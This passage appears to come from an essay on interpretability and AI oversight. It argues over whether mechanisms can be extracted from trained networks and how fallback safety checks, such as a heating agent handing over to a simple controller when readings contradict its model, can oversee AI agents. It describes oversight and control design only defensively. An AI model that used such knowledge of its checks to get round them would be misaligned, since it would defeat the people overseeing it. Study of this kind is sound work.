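Posner and colleagues instead conclude from this difficulty that explanatory structure "cannot simply be extracted after training" and that training has to encourage it. This is too strong as a general rule, since researchers extracted the rotation method from the small network that learned to add remainders. It is more convincing for cases like the planetary orbits, because interpretability tools can't find a mechanism that a network never learned, and the network given a long history of positions had largely learned curves instead of forces.

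How much oversight depends on a mechanistic model varies with the harm. A furnace's safety switch cuts the gas when the metal gets too hot, and it needs no model of the weather, the residents or the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues give similar examples, such as a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot make certain pathogens. They also suggest that a self-driving car should continually check whether its world model's assumptions hold and, if they don't, switch to a backup system with a smaller set of safety rules. The heating agent could do the same. If the model predicts 20 degrees and the thermometer shows 12.5, the agent could hand over to a simple controller and call an engineer, without knowing about the window. This works for harms that develop slowly and that a reliable instrument can detect. If the harm itself would be the first sign of an error, as with carbon monoxide in a house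 with no detector, the overseer has to rely on a model that already contains the mechanism.
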